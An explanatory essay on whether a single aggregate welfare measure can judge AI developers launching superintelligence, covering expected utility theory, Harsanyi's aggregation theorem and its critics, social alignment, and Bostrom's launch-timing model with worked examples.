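# Can one measure of human welfare judge AI developers that trade risk against benefit?

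## What it means to judge a developer by one measure of human welfare

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions whose consequences fall mostly on other people. The most extreme example is launching a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Such a system might cure most diseases and lengthen almost everyone's life. It might also kill everyone, if it pursued goals that its developer did not intend and could not correct. One way to judge a developer facing this choice is to score each possible future for humanity on a single scale, weight each score by its probability, and ask whether the launch raised or lowered the total. Economists and philosophers developed the parts of such a scale, mostly for other purposes. Developers who say their mission is to benefit all of humanity invite outsiders to judge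 them by it.

Instead of the common comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient's daily risk of dying without surgery is small but accumulates, while the operation could either kill the patient or add many years of better health. Bostrom argues that waiting is dangerous for humanity too, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and technologies other than AI carry their own risks. Anyone assessing a launch therefore has to compare it with a baseline of what would have happened without it, which already includes many deaths.

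The analogy involves only one patient, who makes the decision. A launch affects about eight billion people of different ages and states of health, and almost none of them has a say. Anyone who wants a single measure has to decide how to combine their separate prospects.

Bostrom also treats the launch as a single event. He notes that real deployment may be gradual and scattered, but expects the problem to keep the same structure. Assuming a single event simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the chances a real developer has to stop partway.

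### Giving outcomes numbers

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella therefore has the higher expected utility.

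If the numbers change but keep their order, with 8 for walking dry and unencumbered, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 2 for getting wet, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, and becomes the better choice. An ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes from worst to best, is therefore not enough for choosing between gambles. That requires a cardinal utility function, in which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter. Two people may agree that a successful launch is better than the present course, and that the present course is better than extinction, and still disagree about whether to launch.

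John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, showed in 1944 how to use a person's attitude to gambles to measure the gaps between outcomes. To apply their method to a launch, we assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a successful launch, then ask a person what probability of success would make her indifferent between launching and carrying on as now. That probability is the number for the present course, so it gets 0.75 if she answers 75% and 0.99 if she answers 99%. The endpoints are arbitrary. If we used 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, an answer of 75% would give the present course 4, and none of her choices would change.

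A person can't use a utility function built from her own answers about gambles to decide whether a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone is worth the risk, because her answer to that question was used to build it. The method does make her choices consistent, because her answers about simple gambles commit her to answers about complicated ones. Someone who wants to persuade her that a gain justifies a risk needs to base the utility function on something else, such as years of life or income, and defend that choice.

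### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The method works only for a person whose preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes them and the usual doubts about them. Under completeness, she either prefers one of any two options or counts them as equally good. It's questionable whether anyone must be able to do this, for example when choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Under transitivity, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Someone who violates transitivity will trade in a circle, paying a little along the way, and end up where she started with less money.

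Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcomes, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as desirable as getting the middling one for certain. No outcome can then be so terrible that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people who feel that they would accept no chance of death in return for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. This example shows that people accept some gambles of this type, but not how small the probability of human extinction would have to be before a launch was acceptable. A person who insists that no probability of extinction is small enough, whatever the gain, rejects continuity, and no ordinary utility function represents her preferences.

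The condition people most famously break is independence, which says that if two gambles share a component, that component should make no difference to which of them a person prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample in the early 1950s. In one version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, she can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing whichever option she picks, so she chooses between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. The two choices differ only in what the 66 shared tickets pay, so no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. People who choose this way have a reason that many find respectable,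 which is that a small chance of ending up with nothing matters more when they could have had a certain payment.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational person has to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

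An older argument for maximising expected utility needs no axioms. Over many repetitions of the same gamble, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one, so maximising expected utility works best in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and it's unclear why facts about endless repetition should guide a single choice. The argument fits a launch even less well, because after a failure there would be no more launches to average over.

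### One number for everyone

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the welfare of many individuals into one ranking or score, and a global utility function is a social welfare function that covers all of humanity. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson gave the idea its usual form, W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a state of society and Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in that state. All the controversy is over the choice of W. In the simplest version, W is the sum, so everyone's utility counts equally. W can also be the minimum, which ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person. Economists usually name this version after the philosopher John Rawls, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that Rawls applied his own principle to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to utilities. For three people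 with utilities of 1, 2 and 5, raising the middle person to 3 increases the sum from 8 to 9 but leaves the minimum at 1.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, apply social welfare functions to AI. They distinguish a system that serves its operator's goals from one that serves society's, and they attribute the difference to externalities, which are effects on others who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. A risk of catastrophe that a developer imposes on the rest of the world fits that description well. Korinek and Balwit ask that the calculation include the costs and benefits to everyone, weighted as society would choose. This doesn't require externalities to be zero, since an AI system that displaces some jobs may still create enough value to be worth having. They also warn that social welfare functions, as commonly used, consider only consequences and so may leave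 out duties that society cares about, and that they assume a complete ranking of all the options, which a divided society may not have.

Combining people's utilities requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method doesn't provide them. Two people can both put extinction at 0, the present course at 0.75 and a successful launch at 1, even if one regards success as paradise and the other as mildly pleasant. Their numbers are identical because each person's scale runs from her own worst outcome to her own best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens treating such numbers as equal amounts of welfare to treating an A in differential equations as equivalent to an A in basket weaving.

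Using the sum requires comparing gains and losses across people, while using the minimum requires comparing levels to find who is worst off. Without any comparisons between people, almost the only rule left is unanimity, which counts a change as an improvement if it is better for everybody. Unanimity can't rank most large decisions, because they help some people and hurt others. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 formalized this difficulty, and John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the best-known formal argument for a weighted sum.

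People often measure welfare in a common unit, such as years of life. Counting years is convenient, but it is also a moral choice, because it treats a year as worth the same to a healthy 25-year-old as to a frail 85-year-old.

When outcomes are uncertain, welfare can be assessed ex ante, by people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, or ex post, by what they end up with. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1967 how the two assessments can conflict. Suppose that either Ann or Bob will get a benefit worth 1 and the other will get 0. The expected total is 1 whether a planner gives the benefit to Ann, gives it to Bob or tosses a coin for it. A planner who maximises the expected total is therefore indifferent between the three options, yet the coin toss seems fairer because it gives both people a chance. The philosopher John Broome added a fourth option, in which a coin toss gives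 either both of them 1 or both of them 0. The expected total and each person's prospects are the same as with Diamond's coin, but now the two also end up equal. It's hard to find a rule that ranks the four options as these intuitions suggest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls defining social welfare under uncertainty "still a matter of bafflement".

A launch that might kill everyone resembles Broome's coin more than Diamond's, because everyone shares the same fate. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies, which leaves no inequality between them.

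### Outcomes, decisions and organisations

A social welfare function ranks outcomes, but people who use one to judge a developer often also want to judge the decision to launch or the organisation that made it.

Suppose a developer launches despite a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the launch succeeds. The decision may still have been terrible, because a fair judge looks at the evidence available when the developer decided, and a gamble with those odds succeeds seven times in ten however reckless it is. Unlike most gambles, a launch that could kill everyone leaves people to judge it only if it succeeds. Anyone who judged developers only by outcomes would therefore never fault one for taking this risk.

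Judging the decision requires choosing whose probabilities to use. The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework takes the probabilities as given, but they aren't given for a launch or for most real choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still decide how far they apply to the day of her climb. A probability could be a person's actual degree of confidence, an objective chance, or the degree of confidence that the evidence warrants. If a judge used the developer's actual confidence, an overconfident developer would pass a test that a careful one failed. The warranted degree of confidence seems the better choice, although it constrains the judgment little under deep uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities and experts reasonably hold very different ones.

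Korinek and Balwit count organisations as agents whenever it is useful to describe them as pursuing goals, so a company may count as an agent that makes a product to earn profits. They call this definition shallow and distinguish it from the idea of a morally accountable agent, so a company can have goals in their sense without being open to blame. Judging an organisation would mean looking at its pattern of conduct over the years, such as what it tests, what it tells outsiders, and whether it stops when the evidence turns bad. Any single decision may be better or worse than that pattern.

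A standard of what is best is also different from a procedure for deciding. Someone might believe that the best decision is the one with the highest expected welfare for humanity and still think that no developer should try to calculate it. The calculation is long, the inputs are uncertain, and the person doing it may have a financial interest in one answer. A fixed limit on risk, or a requirement to get outside approval, might produce more welfare than a company's own attempts to maximise it. Korinek and Balwit describe their ideal of AI that follows society's full set of preferences as "more a conceptual benchmark than a guideline for actual implementation". They also warn that an altruist who tries to do what society wants, but is wrong about what that is, becomes a dictator if no democratic process can correct him.

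### A launch decision with two groups

This invented case uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Half of humanity has 10 years of life left and the other half has 60. A successful launch adds 20 years to each person's life. A launch has a 30% chance of failing, and failure kills everyone at once. The only alternative is never to launch.

| Years of life left | Old half | Young half |
| --- | --- | --- |
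| No launch | 10 | 60 |
| Successful launch (70%) | 30 | 80 |
| Failed launch (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Expected years if the developer launches | 21 | 56 |

The last row comes from 0.7 × 30 = 21 for the old and 0.7 × 80 = 56 for the young. A launch therefore raises the expected years of the old from 10 to 21 and lowers those of the young from 60 to 56. The old have less to lose and the same 20 years to gain. A launch increases their expected years if the probability of catastrophe is below two thirds, but it increases those of the young only if the probability is below a quarter. The 30% in the example lies between these thresholds.

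Bostrom considers a similar gain in one of his simpler cases, where average remaining life rises from 40 years to 60. The example here uses two age groups because a single average can't show a conflict between them. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody is born, an extra year is as good as an ordinary one, the developer can't wait for a safer design, and everyone knows the probabilities.

The табle's entries are in years, and converting them to utilities requires a further decision. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that it could make sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Extra years may lose value in a similar way, and the curvature of the utility function describes how quickly they do. An old person who cared much more about her next ten years than about the twenty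 after that could reasonably turn down a launch that more than doubled her expected lifespan.

The interests of the old and the young conflict only before the outcome of the launch is known. Afterward, either both groups have gained 20 years or both have lost everything, so the old have not gained at the expense of the young in either case.

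## The case for adding up everyone's expected welfare

One way to settle the conflict between the old and the young is to add up everyone's expected years. A launch gives each old person 11 more expected years and takes 4 from each young person. The two groups are the same size, so the average rises from 35 years to 38.5. Across eight billion people, the old gain 44 billion years and the young lose 16 billion. A successful launch would bring the average to 55 years, so launching increases the sum whenever the probability of success exceeds 35/55. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is then about 36%.

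Half the population would still expect to lose, and nobody would compensate them. Anyone who defends adding up welfare needs to explain to the young why other people's gains should outweigh their losses. The classical utilitarians, who held that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, gave almost no explanation. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up welfare and John Stuart Mill barely mentioned doing so, and that neither explained why welfare should be added rather than combined in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to provide a reason in the 1950s.

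### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from rankings of gambles. He assumed that each individual's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Economists call this last premise Pareto indifference. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual ones:

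V = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here V is society's utility function, Uᵢ is person i's, aᵢ is the weight on that person, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. These premises alone would allow a negative weight, which would turn one person's gain into a social loss. A stronger version of the Pareto premise prevents this by adding that a gamble is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

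A society has no mind, so it cannot rank gambles itself. Harsanyi explained that he always used "social preferences" to mean some particular individual's judgments about social welfare. For an AI launch, that individual could be a regulator, a voter or the developer's chief executive.

Harsanyi also accepted that real people sometimes break the axioms, for example because they love danger. In those cases he relied on the preferences they would have with perfect information and careful reasoning. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) instead follows the philosopher John Broome and replaces preferences with what is good for each person. On that reading, a young person's enthusiasm for a launch doesn't count in its favour unless the launch is a good prospect for her.

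It's less obvious that society's ranking has to satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi (1978) argued that policy decisions must satisfy them because they follow from the laws of probability and two other principles. The first is that lotteries offering the same prizes with the same probabilities are equally good. The second, the sure-thing principle, is that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A regulator who rejected the sure-thing principle might block a plan certain to turn out no worse than the alternative. Diamond's coin toss is the standard reason to doubt that the axioms apply to society's ranking, since the toss's fairness seems to depend on more than its results.

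Under Pareto indifference, social judgments depend entirely on how individuals fare, not on what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Extinction is then bad only because of what it does to individuals. Someone who thinks the survival of human culture matters apart from its effects on individuals would have to give up this premise. The premise is also harder to accept when people disagree about the probabilities, as they do for AI.

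The theorem has a short proof for two people, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give using gifts of fruit, but the same steps work for lives. Let Ann's and Bob's utilities each run from 0 for immediate death to 1 for the best life available, and let V, society's utility, be 0 if both die. Suppose an outcome gives Ann a utility of x and Bob a utility of y, and compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both of them this outcome and tails kills both. In the second, heads gives Ann her x while Bob dies, and tails gives Bob his y while Ann dies. Each person has an even chance of living under either flip, so both are indifferent between the flips, and by Pareto indifference society is too. Because society goes by expected utility, ½V(x, y) must equal ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y). Doubling both sides gives V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y), so society can value Ann's outcome and Bob's separately and add the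 results.

The remaining step is to find the value of each part. If Ann's utility is x, she is indifferent between her outcome and a gamble that gives her the best life with probability x and death otherwise. If Bob dies either way, the choice makes no difference to him, so society is also indifferent, and V(x, 0) = x × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives V(0, y) = y × V(0, 1). Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of x and y, where each person's weight is the value society places on that person having the best life while the other dies.

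These are Broome's and Diamond's coins again, with lives as the prize. Anyone who thinks the first coin is better because Ann and Bob end up equal has to reject Pareto indifference. Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it.

The proof also relies on outcomes in which Ann lives and Bob dies, although a failed launch would kill them both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that an ethical theory can consider outcomes that are merely logically possible. The theorem holds without such outcomes, but the weights may then not be unique. If the only possible outcomes were no launch, success and failure, many different sets of weights for eight billion people would rank every gamble the same way, so a judge would have to consider more than the launch to find the weights.

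Later theorems establish similar results from weaker assumptions. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) doesn't assume expected utility theory for individuals or for society. It derives a generalised sum from two dominance conditions, one across possible states of the world and one across people. In a generalised sum, society may add up some function of each person's welfare instead of welfare itself. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas extend Harsanyi's theorem to rankings that may leave some options unranked, so rejecting one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms isn't enough to avoid adding.

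Harsanyi also endorsed an argument by Marcus Fleming that doesn't use gambles. It requires at least three people and a principle of separability, under which a choice that affects only two of them doesn't depend on how well off the others are. We can then take a small gain for Ann as a unit, find equally valuable gains for Bob and Cat, and compare outcomes by counting units. Without separability, the value of Bob's gains might change with Cat's situation, so we couldn't compare outcomes this way.

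### Equal weights

A weighted sum could still count some people much more than others. In the two-group example, if a year for a young person counted more than 2.75 times as much as a year for an old person, the young group's loss of 4 years each would outweigh the old group's gain of 11. Harsanyi acknowledged that his postulates didn't determine the relative weights.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ann is at a low level and Bob at a high one, and they swap places. The two outcomes are equally good by impartiality, so Ann's rise must add as much to the sum as Bob's fall subtracts. Since this holds for every pair of levels, Ann and Bob must have the same utility function, apart from a constant that cancels out when we compare outcomes.

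Impartiality requires that we can tell when two people are equally well off. Harsanyi thought we often can. He argued that if two people show no observable difference, it would be bad inductive reasoning to assume that one gets more satisfaction from the same circumstances. His argument is weaker for people who differ observably, such as a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old.

The choice of a common unit can change the verdict considerably. Suppose we measured each person's utility from 0 for extinction to 1 for a successful launch, still in proportion to years. The present course would be worth 1/3 to an old person and 3/4 to a young one, and the highest acceptable catastrophe probability would rise from 36% to about 46%. This scale assigns the same total value to an old person's potential 30 years as to a young person's potential 80, so each of the old person's years counts more than twice as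 much. Anyone who says that everybody counts equally therefore has to specify whether each year or each life gets equal weight.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi's other argument, first published in 1953, starts from the idea that a moral judgment is an impartial preference. He asked what a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. She would take on that person's tastes and attitudes as well as his circumstances, so she would value an old man's remaining years as he does. If she is rational, she picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utilities because she is equally likely to be each person.

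For a population of fixed size, the average and the sum rank all options the same way. In the two-group example, someone who doesn't know her age group can expect 35 years without a launch and 38.5 with one, so if she cares only about expected years, she favours launching. An equal chance of being each person already gives everyone equal weight. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Harsanyi saw no need for a separate assumption of equality.

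The impartial chooser still has to make interpersonal comparisons, which Ann's and Bob's own utility functions don't provide. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, she has to place the top and bottom of each person's scale on her own scale.

Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion, because his chooser couldn't use probabilities and had to judge each option by the worst position she might end up in. Applied to years of life, his rule would forbid the launch however small the danger, since the worst result of launching is immediate death and the worst result of not launching is 10 more years.

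Harsanyi's argument at least gives the young a reason, which is that they would have accepted the gamble that now puts them at a disadvantage if they hadn't known their age. A young person can answer that she does know her age and never agreed to be bound by what she would have chosen without knowing it.

### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem. He accepted the mathematics but objected that the utilities it adds up need not measure how well people's lives go, because they represent how people rank gambles. Someone may dislike risk so much that she turns down a gamble with higher expected welfare than a safer option. Her utility function then reflects her caution as well as her welfare.

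This difference can change whether a developer should launch. Suppose that welfare is years of life, but everybody is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of their years. All of Harsanyi's premises can still hold, and with equal weights society adds up the expected square roots. Taking one person from each group, with the same years and probabilities as before, the score without a launch is √10 + √60, or about 10.9. The score with a launch is 0.7 × (√30 + √80), or about 10.1. The developer should then not launch, and the highest acceptable catastrophe probability falls from 36% to about 24%.

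The economist John Weymark made the related point that we don't have to represent a person's ranking of gambles with expected utilities. We could cube the expected utility of each gamble, for example, and the ranking would stay the same. Society's formula would then no longer be a plain sum of the individual numbers, but its judgments wouldn't change. Weymark concluded that the additive form has no ethical significance in itself.

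Harsanyi replied in print that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian while avoiding the name, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi but says that he failed to grasp the objection.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that Sen is right about the theorem on its own. To get a sum of welfare, Harsanyi also needs utility to rise in a straight line with welfare. Otherwise the sum of utilities may favour equality. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with 0, but adding the square roots of each person's welfare makes the equal outcome better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk still think the theorem is important, because it ties the right attitude to risk to the right attitude to inequality. A judge who is neutral about risks to one person's welfare must also be neutral about how welfare is spread across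 people.

One way to complete Harsanyi's argument is therefore to show that people should be neutral about risks to their welfare. On this view, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Broome admits that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good as keeping what you have. The argument for it is indirect. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it lies midway between caution and recklessness. That seems a weak reason to tell cautious people that they are wrong about what is good for them.

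Broome also replies, less directly, that welfare may have no exact quantities until we define them. We can often tell which of two lives is better without knowing what it would mean for one to be twice as good. In that case, we're free to let people's rankings of gambles define the quantities, and Bernoulli's hypothesis becomes true by definition. Greaves develops a similar view and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She compares it to saying that one box is "twice the size" of another, which could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. She argues that "well-being" was ambiguous in this way before decision theory existed, so Harsanyi didn't confuse it with something else when he chose one precise meaning.

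Defining welfare this way preserves the claim that society should maximise total welfare, but not the 36% figure. If everyone ranks gambles by the square root of years, welfare is the square root of years, and a launch with a 30% chance of catastrophe reduces the total. The 36% figure requires a measure that treats every year as worth the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the time trade-off, a method from health economics that adds up welfare over a lifetime, excludes diminishing returns to longevity. Using Harsanyi's theorem to assess a launch therefore requires evidence about how people rank gambles with their own lives, which a table of life expectancies doesn't provide.

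Other replies try to answer Sen without redefining welfare. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a framework that makes it easier to compare with other derivations of utilitarianism, and claimed to have answered at least one of Sen's major objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, took up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of welfare to add up. They start with a classical utilitarian who has such a concept and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that she can extend this ranking to gambles while respecting Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, her ranking must also match a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal through gambles, so the two sums must rank riskless outcomes in the same order. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, this can happen only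 when each person's utility rises in a straight line with that person's welfare. Any other judge who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then also rank outcomes by a sum of welfare, though possibly with unequal weights.

The result depends on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend her ranking. In the square-root case she can't, because adding up years conflicts with people's own caution about gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian would give up the assumption, but someone who isn't yet a utilitarian has no reason to grant it. Fleurbaey and Mongin themselves say that their result answers Sen but doesn't establish utilitarianism.

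### Alignment with society as a whole

Economists and computer scientists have used the same tools to define what it would mean for AI to serve everyone. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it serves its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it serves society's goals. If a recommendation system maximises engagement as its owner intended but increases political polarisation, it is directly but not socially aligned. In their ideal case, society has a complete ranking of the options and is itself the operator, which builds, runs and fully controls the system. The system could then maximise a social welfare function, and their first example is the equally weighted sum of everyone's welfare.

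That sum can mean different things. Korinek and Balwit note that if each person's utility is proportional to their consumption, maximising the sum means maximising total consumption, however unequally people share it. A welfare function can include duties and rights by penalising violations, but they think it is hard to determine how large the penalty should be. They also warn that imposing a bad welfare function does harm even when intentions are good.

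Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government*, define alignment more strictly. Their autonomous agent is aligned only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, with later welfare discounted. They allow a family of welfare functions, including the ordinary average and the utility of the worst-off person. The right choice depends mostly on how far we can measure and compare people's utilities. If people judge gambles by those same utilities, Harsanyi's theorem leaves only the ordinary average, because every other function in the family sometimes ranks one gamble above another when everyone is indifferent between them.

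Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population and its preferences stay the same over time, which is an awkward assumption for a decision that might kill everyone. They also propose a separate safeguard against destructive actions, those that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory. Extinction is presumably such a state, so a launch could maximise expected welfare and still be destructive in their sense.

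Korinek and Balwit use a partial ranking because a complete one isn't achievable. It includes only the comparisons on which people generally agree, and a system is socially misaligned only if its choices contradict that agreement. They expect less agreement in larger groups, but believe that humanity as a whole is nearly unanimous on a few points, including the need for basic AI safety to avoid extinction. Societies often express such agreements as rights, which protect certain things and leave the rest open.

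People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how much risk of it is acceptable. If everyone in the two-group example wants to maximize their expected years of life, the old and the young disagree about a launch at 30% risk, so Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking can't rank launching against not launching. Adding up everyone's expected welfare can, because it weighs the gains of the old against the losses of the young. This requires a common unit of welfare and a weight for each person.

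## Counting only people now alive

Anyone who adds up welfare also has to decide whose welfare to include. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or who will exist whatever the developer does. It leaves out generations who will be born only if humanity survives, so on this view extinction is bad only because of what it does to people alive today. The two-group example assumed that nobody is born, so this question did not arise.

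Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and asks when a developer should launch superintelligence. He treats the world's population as a single average person and looks for the launch date that gives this person the longest expected life. He considers only what he calls "mundane" matters, which excludes digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and he leaves possible future generations for later work. In a 2003 article on "astronomical waste", he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

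### Launching now or never

Besides her odds of surviving surgery, the heart patient in Bostrom's analogy may consider how much better she would feel afterwards, how much she cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom's simplest model leaves out these last three factors, and in it the developer can only launch now or never launch.

Without a launch, the average person in the model has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the catastrophe probability, a launch increases expected years of life when

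(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success raised the average only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable probability would be 33%. Better health would raise these limits. With 60 years to look forward to, each twice as good as a year now, the limit is 67%.

### How long to wait

A developer might also launch later, when the system is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting reduces the catastrophe probability, but some people die before the launch and miss its benefits. The model uses these quantities:

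- t is the number of years until the launch.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the developer launches today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly fall gives an r of about 0.105.

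The catastrophe probability after t years is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow success.

To find the best date, we set the derivative of E(t) to zero. After dividing by the chance of surviving until the launch, this gives

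1 − m₀(1 − p)/m₁ + rp/m₁ = 0.

The 1 is the extra year of ordinary life that a year's delay provides. The next term is the cost of possibly dying before a launch that would have succeeded, and the last is the benefit of a safer launch. Rearranging gives p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is the catastrophe probability at which the developer should stop waiting. Substituting p₀e^(−rt) for p and solving for t gives the optimal delay:

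t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the developer should launch at once.

Suppose that each year of safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. At a probability of 50%, another year of work lowers it by 5 percentage points, which adds about 70 expected years of life per person. The 2.5% chance of dying during that year subtracts only about 17 years, because the launch might have failed anyway, so the developer should wait. At 10%, another year of work adds only 14 years and the risk of dying first subtracts more than 30, so the developer should launch. The gain and the loss are equal at about 19%. A developer who starts at 20% should therefore wait 0.7 years, and one who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

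The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the initial risk is 50%, the developer should launch immediately if safety improves by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. If safety improves by 90% a year, a delay of 1.7 years is enough. Bostrom's published table wrongly gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and yearly progress of 1%, where the formula gives about 31.

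Waiting can also resolve the conflict in the two-group example. Suppose the 30% risk falls by a tenth each year, and a later success still gives the old 30 years from today and the young 80. After two years the risk is about 24%. Launching then gives the young about 61 expected years, slightly more than the 60 they have without a launch, and gives the old about 23, compared with 21 if the developer launches today. Both groups gain from waiting because everyone in the example has at least 10 years left, so nobody dies in those two years.

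Waiting is harmful in Bostrom's model because people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Across eight billion people, that is 200 million deaths in the first year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The two rates differ because real deaths are concentrated in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average while few die soon. If we put 0.8% into the condition for launching, the risk at which the developer should stop waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. A developer who starts at 20% risk should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

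The death rate also explains why this approach allows so much more risk than one based on humanity's survival. Bostrom cites an earlier model, published by Binder in 2021, in which the developer tries to maximise the chance that humanity survives. Waiting in that model risks extinction from other causes at a yearly rate h, so the developer should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to h/(h + r), where r is the yearly rate at which safety improves. If h is 0.1% and r is 10%, the limit is about 1%. Bostrom's condition is almost the same when the gain is large, but it uses the death rate of individuals instead of the extinction rate of the species.

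Binder concluded that a government that cares mainly about its own survival, and sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, would launch at a risk of about 9%, long before the best time for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then increase the danger of extinction if it made the system just safe enough for that government to launch.

### Discounting, quality of life and curvature

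Bostrom then adds three complications. First, he applies a discount rate of 3%, which means people care less about a year of life the later it comes. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years without a launch are worth about 18, so most of the advantage of a very long life disappears. Second, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Third, he assumes that each additional year is worth less the more years a person has, with a curvature (gamma) of 0.26.

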